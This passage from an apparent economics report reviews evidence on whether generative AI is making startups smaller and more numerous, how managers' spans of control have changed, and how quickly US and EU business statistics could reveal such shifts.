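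The timing is harder to explain, because employment began to fall in the first quarter after ChatGPT's release, when the technology was new and unreliable. *Leaner Startups, More Founders* (Bowen, 2026) reports that only 23% of small businesses used generative AI in 2023. Gupta and colleagues got similar results when they left out technology industries, startups with venture capital, and states such as California and New York, so a slump in those groups can't account for the whole effect. But some of the early decline may have had other causes.

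The same team also compared 464,877 US firms with LinkedIn profiles by age. At full exposure, employment fell by about 12% at firms up to five years old and by about 3% at firms over 25 years old with more than 1,000 employees. Firms between those ages showed no clear change. This is the most direct evidence that young firms respond first, or at least more strongly.

Output doesn't seem to have fallen. Exposed startups became more likely to rank in the top fifth for sales per employee, a sign of scale without mass. They also made 64% more code contributions on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share software. The sales figure is better evidence because AI can produce a lot of code that adds little value, but sales data were available for fewer than half of the startups.

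Startups founded after ChatGPT's release could plan for AI from the first day, and they have shrunk more. Bena and colleagues measured startups at the end of the year in which they were founded, when the average one had 4.6 employees. In industries more exposed to AI, startups founded in 2023 and 2024 were nearly 25% smaller, or about one person smaller, than expected from earlier trends and less exposed industries. The number of startups with a single employee rose in exposed industries, while the number with over ten employees rose in less exposed ones.

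To link the change more closely to AI, Bena and colleagues searched websites, job advertisements and interviews for signs of how each startup used it. Among startups whose products depend on generative AI, those founded before 2022 averaged 4.69 employees and those founded after 2022 averaged 3.87. The average size of other startups hardly changed. The early and late AI startups may be different kinds of business, though. A company that sold generative AI in 2020 probably had to build much of the technology itself, while a company founded in 2024 could rent it.

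Bowen works for Gusto, which runs payroll for more than 500,000 small and medium-sized US businesses. He used its records to compare firms founded in 2024 with firms founded in 2023 in information and professional services. One year after founding, the 2024 firms had about 6% fewer employees. The difference was 16% in the San Francisco Bay Area and about 10% in other technology hubs, with no clear difference elsewhere or in other industries. The geographic pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, which spread early in those places, but two years of new firms are too few to establish a trend. Payroll data may also miss firms that never hire anyone, which are the most extreme cases.

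In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared AI-native startups with others of the same industry and age. Among nearly 2,900 companies from Y Combinator, a program that invests in startups and advises them, the AI-native ones had 25% fewer employees. In a much larger sample of venture-backed US companies from the database PitchBook, the gap was 12%, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*.

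The results may differ partly because of how Kim and Koning identified AI companies. Buteau explains in *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm* that Y Combinator startups label themselves, but the researchers trained a program to classify PitchBook companies from their descriptions. Classification errors put some AI-native firms in the comparison group and some ordinary firms in the AI group, which makes the gap look smaller. Y Combinator may also attract founders who are unusually keen on small teams. The 12% figure is safer for a forecast about startups in general.

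AI startups from Y Combinator had about 13 employees on average, 69% fewer than the roughly 42 at its other startups. Adjusting for industry and age reduces the gap to 25%, so most of the raw difference reflects which industries AI startups are in and how young they are.

AI-native startups also had flatter hierarchies than comparable startups, by half a level on a seven-level seniority scale. Their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower, and their share of engineers was 13% higher.

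| Study | Which startups | Compared with | Difference in employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Founded 2018–2021, average exposure | Similar startups with no exposure | −2.5% |
| Bena and colleagues | Founded 2023–2024, higher exposure | Earlier startups and less exposed industries | Nearly −25% |
| Bowen | Founded 2024, two sectors | Founded 2023, same sectors | −6% |
| Kim and Koning, Y Combinator | AI-native | Other startups of same industry and age | −25% |
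| Kim and Koning, PitchBook | AI-native | Other startups of same industry and age | −12% |

All five estimates are in the same direction, and the smallest is for startups that already had staff when ChatGPT was released. The large percentages come from very small firms, where one fewer hire is a large share of headcount. They don't show that a company that would have grown to 1,000 people will now stop at 750. The Y Combinator gap lasted for at least three years after companies left the program, but none of these startups has had time to become a large employer.

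The studies disagree on whether startups shrink because their staff use AI or because their products contain it. Kim and Koning found that selling a product with AI built into it predicted a smaller workforce. The presentation company Gamma, for example, serves millions of users with about 30 employees because its software, rather than a designer, makes their slides. AI-native firms also named tools such as GitHub Copilot in job advertisements 2.6 times as often as other firms, but Kim and Koning found that naming them did not predict a smaller workforce. Bena and colleagues, by contrast, found that startups using AI internally also became smaller, falling from 7.56 employees to 5.35. Job advertisements are poor evidence on this question because firms that advertise many jobs are usually growing.

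Imas and colleagues cite Kim and Koning's result when interpreting the evidence so far. They expect more small firms, and they expect existing companies to change the mix of their staff more than the number. This pattern fits the early part of the path in their model. It gives forecasters a definite direction to look for, but Imas and colleagues drew their conclusion after seeing the data, so only later startups can provide a real test.

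### More new firms

Bena and colleagues also counted new firms in narrowly defined US industries from 2020 to 2024. After generative AI became widely available, entry rose by about 20% more in industries with above-average exposure to it than in the rest. They measured exposure by what people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. A measure taken that late could pick out industries because they were already booming. But it ranks industries much as older measures do, and a measure based on Microsoft's chatbot gave similar results.

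Other estimates are smaller. Bena and colleagues found a difference of 3.8% when they used official figures on business applications, which new businesses file to get a tax number. Those figures cover only about 20 broad sectors, each of which mixes exposed and unexposed industries. Gupta and colleagues studied the kind of startups that attract venture capital. Across 8,665 combinations of industry and state, they found 6% more new startups per quarter where exposure was above the median.

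Part of that rise may have come from investors. After ChatGPT's release, venture capital firms that specialized in exposed industries made first investments that were about 12% smaller, but they backed 7% to 8% more startups. A smaller first investment gives a startup a reason to hire fewer people, even if it makes little use of AI.

Layoffs could also produce many small firms if people who lose their jobs start businesses for lack of a better choice. Bena and colleagues found little sign of this. Founders in exposed industries increasingly came from fast-growing employers, and no more often than before from shrinking ones. They were also no more likely than before to take a pay cut.

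*Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) finds that between October 2022 and March 2026, business applications rose by 46% in professional services, which is highly exposed to AI, and by 7% in construction, which is not. Across 19 sectors, applications grew by about 15 percentage points more for each additional point on an index of AI exposure, which runs from −2 for agriculture to 2 for finance. Finance is an exception to this pattern, since it is the most exposed sector but its applications grew by less than 7%.

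In Gallacher's data, the link with exposure appeared briefly in early 2023, faded, and returned in the spring of 2024. It has been statistically significant in every month since May 2024 and has tended to grow. This timing fits the spread of AI better than it fits an immediate response to ChatGPT. However, the average effect over the whole period after November 2022 is not significant.

Remote work is a serious rival explanation for the growth in applications, because the jobs that AI can help with are mostly jobs that people can do from home. Across the 19 sectors, the correlation between AI exposure and remote work is 0.91. When Gallacher used 82 narrower industries and included both measures, remote work still predicted the growth in applications and AI exposure did not. Gallacher considers the two too closely connected to separate, so a forecaster can't tell from the applications data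 alone which one matters.

Many of these new businesses may never employ anyone. Total applications rose between October 2022 and March 2026, but applications from businesses that planned to pay wages fell overall, though they held up better in the sectors most exposed to AI. If this continues, the number of businesses could grow quickly while the official count of firms with employees hardly changes.

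In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a similar surge in China, where 12.8 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into hexagons of about five square kilometers and compared those where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with others in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the hexagons with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. The difference adds up to 6.0% of all new firms in China over two years.

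The Chinese estimate depends heavily on a few places with a very large number of registrations. In one check, Cai and colleagues capped extreme values, which lowered the gain from 5.0 firms to 2.5, or about 3% of new firms by the same calculation. ChatGPT was also not officially available in mainland China, although Chinese companies launched their own chatbots from 2023.

Small firms accounted for the entire increase, while fewer large ones opened. But Cai and colleagues define a small firm by its registered capital, which must be below one million yuan, and not by its number of employees. Their closest measure of team size, the number of executives at each new firm, fell by only 0.8%. The study is good evidence that people started more firms with less money, but weak evidence that those firms had fewer workers.

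Economic power does not necessarily spread out when more firms enter. Bena and colleagues found that only 1.3% of AI-native startups built core AI models or infrastructure. Almost 95% relied moderately or heavily on AI services from other companies, a few of which supply most of the underlying models. An industry's C4 could therefore fall while concentration rose among its AI suppliers, which are counted in a different industry's statistics.

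### How entry lowers the average

New firms alone can lower average firm size, as in the earlier example of small suppliers that start up with the help of computers. Suppose six firms with four employees each enter an industry of 100 firms that average 11 employees. Total employment rises from 1,100 to 1,124, but average firm size falls 3.6%, from 11 to 10.6. If all six new firms later fail, the average returns to 11, which looks like growth in firm size even though no firm has grown.

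Gupta and colleagues found that the average startup in exposed markets became about 4% smaller, close to the figure in this example. Most of this decline must have come from smaller firms rather than from increased entry. New startups were 7% smaller and existing ones 6% smaller. The number of new startups per quarter rose 6%, but this added only about 1% to the total number of startups, since most were older. One additional four-person firm for every 100 would lower the average by just 0.6%.

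These estimates come from separate calculations and aren't fully consistent. With 1% more startups and 0.5% fewer employees in total, average size should have fallen by about 1.5%, not 4%. The difference may arise because small markets get more weight in the estimate of average size than in the totals. Average size does seem to have fallen, but the 4% figure is less reliable.

Published statistics on average firm size can't distinguish new small firms entering from existing firms shrinking. Bowen avoided most of this problem by comparing each year's new firms at the same age. Another way is to follow the same firms over time, as Gupta and colleagues did for startups founded before 2022.

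### Whether total employment has changed

The two largest US studies seem to disagree about jobs. Gupta and colleagues found that total startup employment in exposed markets fell by 0.5%, which could easily be chance. Gupta said in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* that there are now more startups, each needing fewer workers. Bena and colleagues found that employment at firms less than two years old rose by 7.4% in exposed industries and that average earnings there rose by about 5%.

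Most of the disagreement disappears when the same firms are compared. Gupta and colleagues also found a rise in employment at newly founded startups, of about 5%, which is close to 7.4%. Their total is flat because it includes slightly older startups, which cut staff. Bena and colleagues found no significant change among firms aged two or more, but that group includes both the older startups and the country's largest employers, so cuts at the startups would be too small to see.

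Bena and colleagues say that the rise in entry more than made up for the smaller size of each startup, but their main figures don't quite support this. If the number of new firms rises by 20% and each is 25% smaller, their total employment falls by 10%. For it to rise by the reported 7.4%, the average new firm could be only about 10% smaller. The three figures come from three different databases, and the 25% figure describes startups listed on Crunchbase, which covers innovative companies, mostly in information technology. The typical new firm in an exposed industry has therefore probably shrunk by much less than 25%.

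Total employment is a poor signal in either case. It could stay flat while the way people start companies changes a great deal, because having more firms raises employment and having smaller firms lowers it.

### Founders, investors and selection

Kim and Koning warn that their results are correlations. Founders choose whether to build a company around AI, and those who do may have preferred small teams of experienced engineers anyway. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that these companies' employees are more likely to be senior, to have attended elite universities and to live in Silicon Valley. Such employees might need fewer colleagues whatever technology they used.

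The studies based on exposure are less open to this problem. Gupta and colleagues measured exposure from the jobs that startups had before ChatGPT's release, when founders couldn't have anticipated it. Bena and colleagues compared whole categories of startups, so their result doesn't depend on which startups chose to use AI. But the founders in exposed categories also changed after 2022. They had more experience in jobs where AI is useful, less experience as managers and somewhat less formal education. Some of the fall in team size could reflect their habits rather than what AI can do.

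Investors' enthusiasm is another complication. AI-native startups in the PitchBook sample had valuations per employee 76% higher than other startups. Having 12% fewer employees would alone raise valuation per employee by only 14%. Most of the difference must therefore come from investors paying more for AI companies, roughly 55% more per company.

*AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status* (Nolan, 2026) describes how much faster startups now reach billion-dollar valuations. These valuations reflect what investors expect, so they are weak evidence that small teams already produce more. If investors lost confidence, value per employee could fall sharply without any change in how these companies work. Sales per employee would be a better measure of scale without mass, but most startups don't publish their sales.

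High valuations may also hide how few people AI-native firms need. A startup that can raise money easily has less reason to economize on staff, so some of these firms may be larger than they would be in a normal market. Companies that want to attract investors also have a reason to call themselves AI companies even if they use little AI, which would make AI-native firms and other firms look more alike than they are.

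### The one-person billion-dollar company

Sam Altman has described a betting pool among technology executives on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company will appear. Such a company would be an easily understood signal of transformative AI, and it is hard to imagine one existing without very capable AI.

The cases reported in 2026 are smaller than a billion-dollar company. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026), from November, is about million-dollar companies. One of the largest examples is Ben Broca's company, which sells AI tools to entrepreneurs. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, Broca founded it in December 2025 and had 10,000 paying customers within months. By July 2026 it was on course for $10 million in revenue that year, had raised $30 million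 from investors, and still had no employees. AI answered customers, helped to write the software and handled refunds.

Whether a one-person company is worth a billion dollars depends on investors as much as on AI. If investors pay 20 times annual revenue, the company needs $50 million in revenue to reach that valuation. If they pay 100 times, it needs $10 million. The first one-person billion-dollar company could therefore appear because the market is overheated, and a fall in valuations could delay it even as AI improves.

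The definition is also loose, since a company with one employee can still depend on contractors or on another firm for its accounting and customer service. Broca's company relies on AI models that others developed. It lost money on many customers because of what it paid to use Claude, and later switched to free Chinese models. Troy Johnston, who runs a credit card app alone in Florida and makes about $3,000 a month from it, worries that rivals can rent the same tools.

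A single record-breaking company is a weak basis for a forecast because it shows what one exceptional founder achieved and very little about the millions of other firms. The first one-person company worth a billion dollars could appear years before AI changes the wider economy. AI could also become transformative through giant companies, without any one-person company ever reaching that value.

Counting one-person businesses above a fixed level of revenue would be more informative. The payments company Stripe found thousands on its platform with more than $1 million in revenue. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number with more than $10 million tripled. Some of this growth could be due to Stripe gaining customers. But that would probably have raised both counts by about the same proportion, and the number above $10 million grew faster.

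Under a power law with exponent α, the share of million-dollar businesses that also exceed $10 million is 10^(−α). If the number of million-dollar businesses doubles and the number above $10 million triples, this share rises by half and α falls by 0.18. By comparison, the exponent for all US firms changed by about 0.01 between 1982 and 2012. The two changes aren't strictly comparable, because Stripe's figures cover one platform and measure revenue, not employees. Stripe's figures still suggest that the largest one-person businesses are becoming more common relative to the rest. A forecaster could check this every year without waiting for a company worth a billion dollars.

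## How many people each manager supervises

A company can change who reports to whom within weeks, without hiring or dismissing anyone, so span of control could respond to AI sooner than firm size or concentration. The AI-native startups that Kim and Koning studied already have flatter hierarchies than similar firms. In the United States, the average span has risen quickly, but the typical manager's team has not grown, and there is little evidence so far that AI caused the rise.

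### A rising average and a steady median

The polling company Gallup tracks how many people report to each US manager. According to Harter's *Span of Control*, the average rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, nearly 50% higher than in 2013. The median stayed at about five to six. Gallup surveys employees online from a randomly recruited panel and weights their answers to match the US population. Harter doesn't say how many managers the span figures cover.

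The table shows how the average can be twice the median. The shares come from Harter's figures, but the average team sizes are assumptions, with the last one chosen to bring the total to 12.1.

| Direct reports | Share of managers | Assumed average team | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 37% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 5–9 | 29% | 7 | 2.0 |
| 10–24 | 22% | 15 | 3.3 |
| 25 or more | 13% | 45 | 5.9 |

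On these assumptions, 13% of managers supervise nearly half of the people. Harter attributes much of the latest rise to a two-percentage-point increase in the share of teams with 25 or more people. If two managers in every hundred go from a team of six to a team of 45 and the other 98 teams stay the same, the mean rises by about 0.8, or two-thirds of the total increase, while the median doesn't change.

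A few huge teams also make the mean sensitive to chance. Team sizes like those in the table have a standard deviation of roughly 16. If Gallup had surveyed 1,000 managers each year, chance alone would change the mean by 1.2 or more about one time in ten. With 5,000 managers a year, a change that large would almost certainly be real.

Some of the largest reported teams may also include people the manager doesn't supervise directly. A store manager might count everyone in the shop, including staff who report to a shift supervisor.

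### Counting managers instead of direct reports

Harter compares Gallup's average with a ratio from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics of about one manager for every 11.5 employees. The two numbers are close, but Gallup's describes individual teams. The ratio divides all employees by all managers, so it can't show whether a few teams are huge.

The ratio also depends on who counts as a manager. Management occupations made up 7.1% of US employment in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or one manager for every 14 employees. But that category leaves out many people who supervise others. For example, the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists 812,210 first-line supervisors under construction and extraction rather than management. The Bureau's *About one in five workers have supervisory role* (2000) uses a much broader definition, which includes team leaders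 who set the pace for others. If one worker in five supervises, there are only five employees per supervisor. A company could therefore raise its ratio by renaming its supervisors "team leads", without changing how anyone works.

News coverage sometimes mixes up these sources. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The megamanager era*, credits the Bureau of Labor Statistics with the data on direct reports and writes that the average has nearly doubled since 2013. Gallup itself reports an increase of nearly 50%.

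Payroll records avoid errors managers make when counting their own teams. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* reports that the payroll company Gusto analyzed 8,500 small businesses and found nearly six non-managers per manager, up from a little over three in 2019. This rise is much faster than the one Gallup found, and it began from a much lower starting point. Many small firms didn't replace managers who left.

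### What earlier technology did to hierarchies

In Garicano's model, managers supervise more people when knowledge is easier to acquire, because workers ask fewer questions. The effect of easier communication is unclear. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers phoned plant managers in 2006 and asked how many people they managed directly. The interviewers were trained to make sure the answer excluded people further down the hierarchy.

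The researchers matched the answers to records of each firm's software. Computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) helps production workers solve problems themselves, and plant managers at firms that used it supervised more people. Intranets, which make communication easier, had no clear effect on the number of people supervised, but headquarters at firms that used them left fewer decisions to plant managers.

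The effect on span was tiny. Bloom and colleagues calculated that a 60% increase in the use of CAD/CAM would be associated with a 0.4% wider span, so a manager with ten reports would have 10.04. The causal evidence is also weaker for span than for their other results. They used a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the software company SAP began, as an instrument for planning software, because nearby firms were more likely to adopt it. They had no similar instrument for CAD/CAM.

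Early AI also seems to have flattened firms. Ivanchev (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and firm-level labor and organizational dynamics*, summarizes a study by Babina and colleagues, the team that linked AI staff to firm growth. When a firm's hiring of AI specialists was one standard deviation higher, the share of entry-level workers rose by 1.6%, while the shares of mid-level and senior managers fell by 0.8% and 0.7%. The gain and the losses nearly cancel, so these are probably percentage points. In a firm where managers were 20% of staff, a fall of 1.5 points would raise the number of employees per manager from 5.0 to 5.4.

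That pattern may not hold for current AI. The firms Babina and colleagues studied added junior staff, but the startups Gupta and colleagues followed after ChatGPT's release mostly cut them. Cutting junior staff makes teams smaller unless firms cut managers too.

*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) measured the layers of hierarchy in 3,128 US public companies from 2016 to 2023. It used the online résumés of seven million employees to track moves between jobs. If many people move from job A to job B and few move back, B ranks higher. Jobs with frequent moves in both directions belong to the same layer. Companies had fewer layers after they began to advertise more AI jobs. This result appeared with all four measures of AI hiring, but only at the 10% significance level, and the comparison can't show that AI was the cause.

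These layers are also closer to job grades than to levels of supervision. The average company in the sample had about 6,800 employees and ten layers. If each layer supervised the one below, managers would have only about 2.5 direct reports each. A company could appear flatter on this measure by removing a job grade, even if every manager kept the same team.

Software for coordinating shared work is a closer parallel to AI assistants. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* finds that firms that adopted such tools later hired fewer managers per non-manager and listed fewer skills in job ads for managers. The study concludes that the tools reduced how much supervision workers needed and did not make managers better at supervising.

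### Whether AI caused the recent rise

Much of the rise came too early for AI agents to have caused it. Gallup's average must have been a little over eight in 2013, so about 70% of the increase since then had happened by 2024. The average grew about 2.7% a year up to 2024 and 11% in 2025. AI could have contributed to that acceleration, but a single year is weak evidence, especially without a sample size.

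Among Gusto's small businesses, the number of people per manager increased first in restaurants and other hospitality firms, at a time when wages were rising fast after the pandemic and borrowing was becoming more expensive. AI can do little of the work in a restaurant, so the near doubling in Gusto's figures is mainly evidence about labor costs rather than AI.

Large technology companies have given similar reasons. Meta has been removing layers since its "year of efficiency" in 2023. In 2024, Amazon announced a plan to reduce its number of managers, and it has cited lower costs and simpler oversight. Google cut vice president and manager roles by 10%. Nolan (2025), in *AI is already upending the corporate org chart*, adds the drug company Moderna and the consulting firm McKinsey to the list and connects the trend to AI. But a company that removes managers while investing in AI has not necessarily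 found a way for AI to do their work. Axios suggests that the cuts help pay for these companies' huge spending on AI.

Comparisons between companies are hard to interpret because the companies that spend the most on AI may also cut the most managers to save money. Their remaining managers would then supervise more people, even if AI had not made supervision any easier.

*Still in Beta* (2026), by the benchmarking organization APQC, reports that nearly two-thirds of software and technology organizations said AI had little or no influence on their decisions about how many people each manager supervises. APQC's *Service Work at Scale* (2026) reports the same answer from more than half of service organizations. If AI were already increasing that number across the economy, software companies should be among the first to notice. AI could still have an indirect effect that these answers miss, for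 example if employees stop bringing questions to their manager, who then has time for a larger team.

Reports of overworked managers also suggest cost-cutting. Betterworks, which sells performance-management software, surveyed 521 business and personnel leaders in the United States and Britain. Of these, 47% said managers had larger teams than three years earlier, and more than 80% said the manager's role had grown (Lagonsin, 2026, *Managers face heavier workloads as AI adds pressure*). If AI had taken over much of the work of supervising, managers could have larger teams without heavier workloads.

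The best way to separate the causes would be to give AI tools to teams within one company in random order, and compare the teams before and after. All the teams would face the same budget cuts, so a wider span in the teams with AI would be much stronger evidence that AI was the cause. If team sizes varied as much as in Gallup's data, the study would need about 4,000 managers in each group to reliably detect a difference of one person, though team sizes probably vary less within a single company.

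It would also have to measure how managers spend their time. Harter reports that the median manager spends 40% of working time on tasks other than managing. Suppose a manager uses the remaining 60% to supervise 12 people, at 5% each. If AI halves the time spent on other tasks, the manager can supervise 16 people, still at 5% each. If AI halves the time each person needs, the manager can supervise 24. Only the second change would loosen the limit on supervision that the theories describe.

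### Why the direction is uncertain

AI could narrow spans before widening them. In the model from *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, AI first takes over routine work, so a firm needs fewer front-line workers but just as many experts for the hard problems. Suppose a manager has ten workers and AI takes over the routine work of three. The other seven still bring the manager all the hard problems that ten used to bring, so the span falls to seven. If AI later helps the workers solve half of those problems themselves, the manager has time to supervise 14.

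The model implies that firms which remove managers early make a mistake, because they run short of experts when they most need them. If the model is right, early AI should reduce the number of people each manager supervises, but that number was higher in 2025.

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, asks how wide spans could eventually become. In this model, each worker takes up a share of the manager's time, made up of a routine part, r, that AI can shrink and a part for important decisions, f, that it can't:

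span = 1 / (r + f)

The table uses made-up values to compare a manager whose decisions take 4% of working time per worker with one whose work is entirely routine.

| Routine part removed by AI | Span if f is 4% and r starts at 6% | Span if f is 0 and r starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Half | 14 | 20 |
| 90% | 22 | 100 |
| All | 25 | No limit |

A rise from 10 to 14 would fit either case. Spans that kept growing well past the old ceiling would be more informative, because they would suggest that AI had begun to take over the important decisions too. But Farach assumes the value of f rather than measuring it, and f surely differs between jobs. Meta has set up an AI engineering unit with 50 employees per manager, which Lichtenberg describes as about double the old outer limit. One unit's plan does not show that such teams work, and 13% of US managers already report having teams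 of 25 or more.

### Managers who also direct AI agents

Surveys of direct reports count people, so they miss any AI agents that a manager directs. A manager who spends 5% of working time on each of 12 people spends 60% of the week on supervision. If 20 agents replace eight of those people and each agent needs 2% of the manager's time, the total is still 60%. The manager now directs 24 workers, twice as many as before, but would report a span of four. An employee who directs ten agents and no people would not count as a manager.

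A fall in the number of people each manager supervises could mean that AI is replacing whole teams, while a rise could mean that AI is helping managers supervise people. Both would be signs of more capable AI, but the two effects would partly cancel out in a national average.

Adding agents to the count would not fully solve this. A manager might give a task to one agent that starts 50 copies of itself, and it is unclear whether the manager then supervises one agent or 51. More useful measures would be how much human time a given amount of agent work requires and how often agents need a person to make a decision. Farach notes that checking each agent may take up a supervisor's time much as checking each worker does, but that this needs a separate test.

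### Span of control as an early warning indicator

The strongest argument for using span of control as an indicator is that it can be published quickly. Gallup published its 2025 average in January 2026, according to CFO Dive, while the Census Bureau takes almost 21 months to publish its figures on firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics takes about a year to publish its occupational data, but a payroll company could publish every month.

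Span could also give a much earlier warning than firm size, because a wider span can remove most of a firm's managers while barely reducing its total staff. Companies' plans might give even earlier notice. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 38% of 775 leaders surveyed by the Conference Board, a business research group, expected AI adoption to leave them with fewer middle managers. But leaders can easily state such expectations without acting on them, and their answers may partly follow fashion.

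False alarms are a serious weakness of this indicator. Gallup's average rose for more than a decade, and Gusto's nearly doubled, largely for reasons that have little to do with AI. Hierarchies also respond to demand. Ewens and Giroud found that drug companies added about 4% more layers after the pandemic began, and the reversal of pandemic hiring could have removed layers at other companies.

The average span also fails the test of direction, since capable AI could raise or lower it. A narrower prediction would be easier to test. Among teams doing similar work, those that use AI more should come to need less of a manager's time per person, without their work getting worse. Gallup already surveys managers and employees, so adding a few questions about AI use, agents and time spent on supervision could begin to show whether this is happening.

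## What business statistics record, and when

Surveys can track spans of control almost as they change. Firm size and concentration are harder to follow, because complete figures come from tax, payroll and census records that government agencies take months or years to collect, match and check.

The table lists seven American sources and one from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. Each delay runs from the end of the period the figures describe to the day of publication.

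| Source | What it counts | Coverage | Frequency | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Dynamics Statistics | Firms and establishments | Most private employers outside farming | Yearly | 21 months |
| Statistics of U.S. Businesses | Enterprises and establishments | Much the same | Yearly, but sales only for years ending in 2 and 7 | About 24 months |
| Economic Census | Firms and establishments | Most sectors | Every five years | 28 months for concentration |
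| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | Establishments | Employers under unemployment insurance laws, including government | Quarterly | 6 months |
| Business Employment Dynamics | Establishments, and firms by size class | Private employers from the row above | Quarterly | 7 months |
| Business Formation Statistics | Applications for a tax number | All applicants, whether or not they ever hire | Monthly | Under 2 weeks |
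| Nonemployer Statistics | Businesses without paid employees | Those with receipts of at least $1,000 in most sectors | Yearly | 21 months |
| Eurostat business demography | Enterprises | European Union | Yearly | 21 months |

### Figures older than their labels

The yearly figures are older than these delays suggest. The Business Dynamics Statistics measure employment as the number of people on the payroll on March 12, according to the Census Bureau's *About this Program*. The 2023 edition therefore describes March 2023, and its figures were 30 months old when the Census Bureau released them in September 2025. It records changes from March 2022 to March 2023, which includes only about three and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

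The Census Bureau's *Tip Sheet Number 18* (2026), from September 4, does not list a newer edition among its recent and upcoming releases. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Marks Small Business Saturday* (2026) reports that in late November the bureau was still using 2023 figures to describe the size of American businesses.

Official concentration figures take even longer to appear. The Census Bureau released the 2022 Economic Census tables on the largest firms on April 24, 2025, according to its *New Economic Census Establishment and Firm Size Statistics Available* (2025). Since ChatGPT appeared a month before the end of 2022, these tables in effect describe the economy before it. The next census covers 2027. If the bureau takes the same time to publish, its first concentration figures from the ChatGPT era will appear in about April 2030.

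Statistics of U.S. Businesses can't fill the gap because it includes sales only in the same years as the census, according to the Census Bureau's *About this Program* page for that series. It also no longer tracks establishment births and deaths. The two-year delay in the table is the Census Bureau's estimate, from a page archived in 2020.

### Quarterly and monthly counts

Most American employers file quarterly reports on their staff and wages for unemployment insurance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adds up these reports in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. For Business Employment Dynamics, it also links each workplace's reports from one quarter to the next, which shows where jobs appear and disappear. *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), released on October 28, covers December 2025 to March 2026.

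This may be the best official source for checking whether new businesses are starting smaller. In the first quarter of 2026, 323,000 new establishments had 949,000 jobs, an average of 2.9 each, and a forecaster could calculate that ratio every three months. However, the data combine startups with new branches of existing companies and leave out businesses that never hire.

The bureau waits three quarters longer to report deaths than births, to make sure that a closed workplace was not just shut for the season. The October release therefore had births through March 2026 but deaths only through June 2025. If AI set off a wave of startups and most of them quickly failed, the openings would show up nine months before the failures.

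The quarterly figures by firm size are noisy. In the first quarter of 2026, firms with 250 or more employees added 255,000 jobs, firms with 50 to 249 lost 5,000, and firms with fewer than 50 lost 67,000. These changes add up to a gain of 183,000 jobs, but the bureau's main total for the quarter is a gain of 88,000. The two totals match only before seasonal adjustment. The gap of 95,000 is larger than the reported loss at the smallest firms, so one quarter's figures can't show which firms are growing.

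State governments have the same reports earlier. Grimoldby (2026) published first-quarter figures in *A Snapshot of Oregon Firms by Size Class* on July 10, more than three months before the national release. Only 4% of Oregon firms with employees had 50 or more, but those firms employed 61% of the workers. If state figures cover only jobs within the state, however, a national chain with 40 workers in Oregon would look like a small firm.

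Business Formation Statistics are the fastest official source. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* of November 12, 2026 reports 501,609 business applications for October. The bureau expects 27,867 of them, or 5.6%, to lead to a business with a payroll within a year.

That second number is a projection based on how earlier applicants behaved. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) had actual counts of new employers only through the end of 2023. If AI lets more founders manage without staff, the bureau will predict too many new employers, and it could take years to discover the error.

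Fast series can also be interrupted. The 2025 federal funding lapse delayed the business applications report due on October 8 until December 12, according to the Census Bureau's *release schedule*.

### Businesses without employees, and Europe

One-person companies appear in the Nonemployer Statistics, which the Census Bureau compiles from income tax records. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases 2024 Nonemployer Statistics* (2026) gives September 29, 2026 as the release date for the 2024 data. According to the Census Bureau, 29.8 million businesses without employees had $1.7 trillion in receipts in 2022, or about $57,000 each on average.

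Successful one-person AI companies would be hard to detect in that average, because another 5,000 businesses with $1 million in receipts each would raise total receipts by only 0.3%. But the bureau also publishes national figures by size of receipts, which a forecaster could use to see whether businesses with high sales and no staff are becoming more common.

European figures take about as long to appear. Eurostat's *3.5 million new businesses opened in 2024 in the EU* (2026) came out on October 1, 2026. It counts 34 million enterprises in 2024, including 3.5 million new ones, and 3.1 million closures. The total includes businesses without employees, so it is not comparable with the number of American employers. The share of enterprises that were new ranged from 6.3% in Austria to 17.5% in Lithuania. Differences that large are probably due more to national tax and registration rules than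 to technology, so it is safer to compare each country with its own past.

### The latest figures on firm size

The average American firm with employees had about 25 of them in 2022, an estimate that combines two sources. The 2022 Economic Census found 136.6 million employees in 8.0 million establishments, or about 17 per establishment (Census Bureau, 2024). *Census Bureau Data Tell the Small Business Story*, a Census article reposted by Morris County EDC, a local development agency, puts the number of firms with 1 to 499 employees that year at 5.53 million. Dividing employees by firms gives 24.7. The firm count omits larger firms, but they are too few to change the result much. The two sources also don't cover exactly the same employers.

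Firms with fewer than 500 employees had 45.9% of employment in 2022, according to Statistics of U.S. Businesses data cited in American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, which leaves 54.1% at larger firms. This split changes slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Small firms accounted for half of net job creation* (2026) reports that small businesses have had slightly less than half of private employment since 1993, though it appears to set the limit for a small business at 250 employees.

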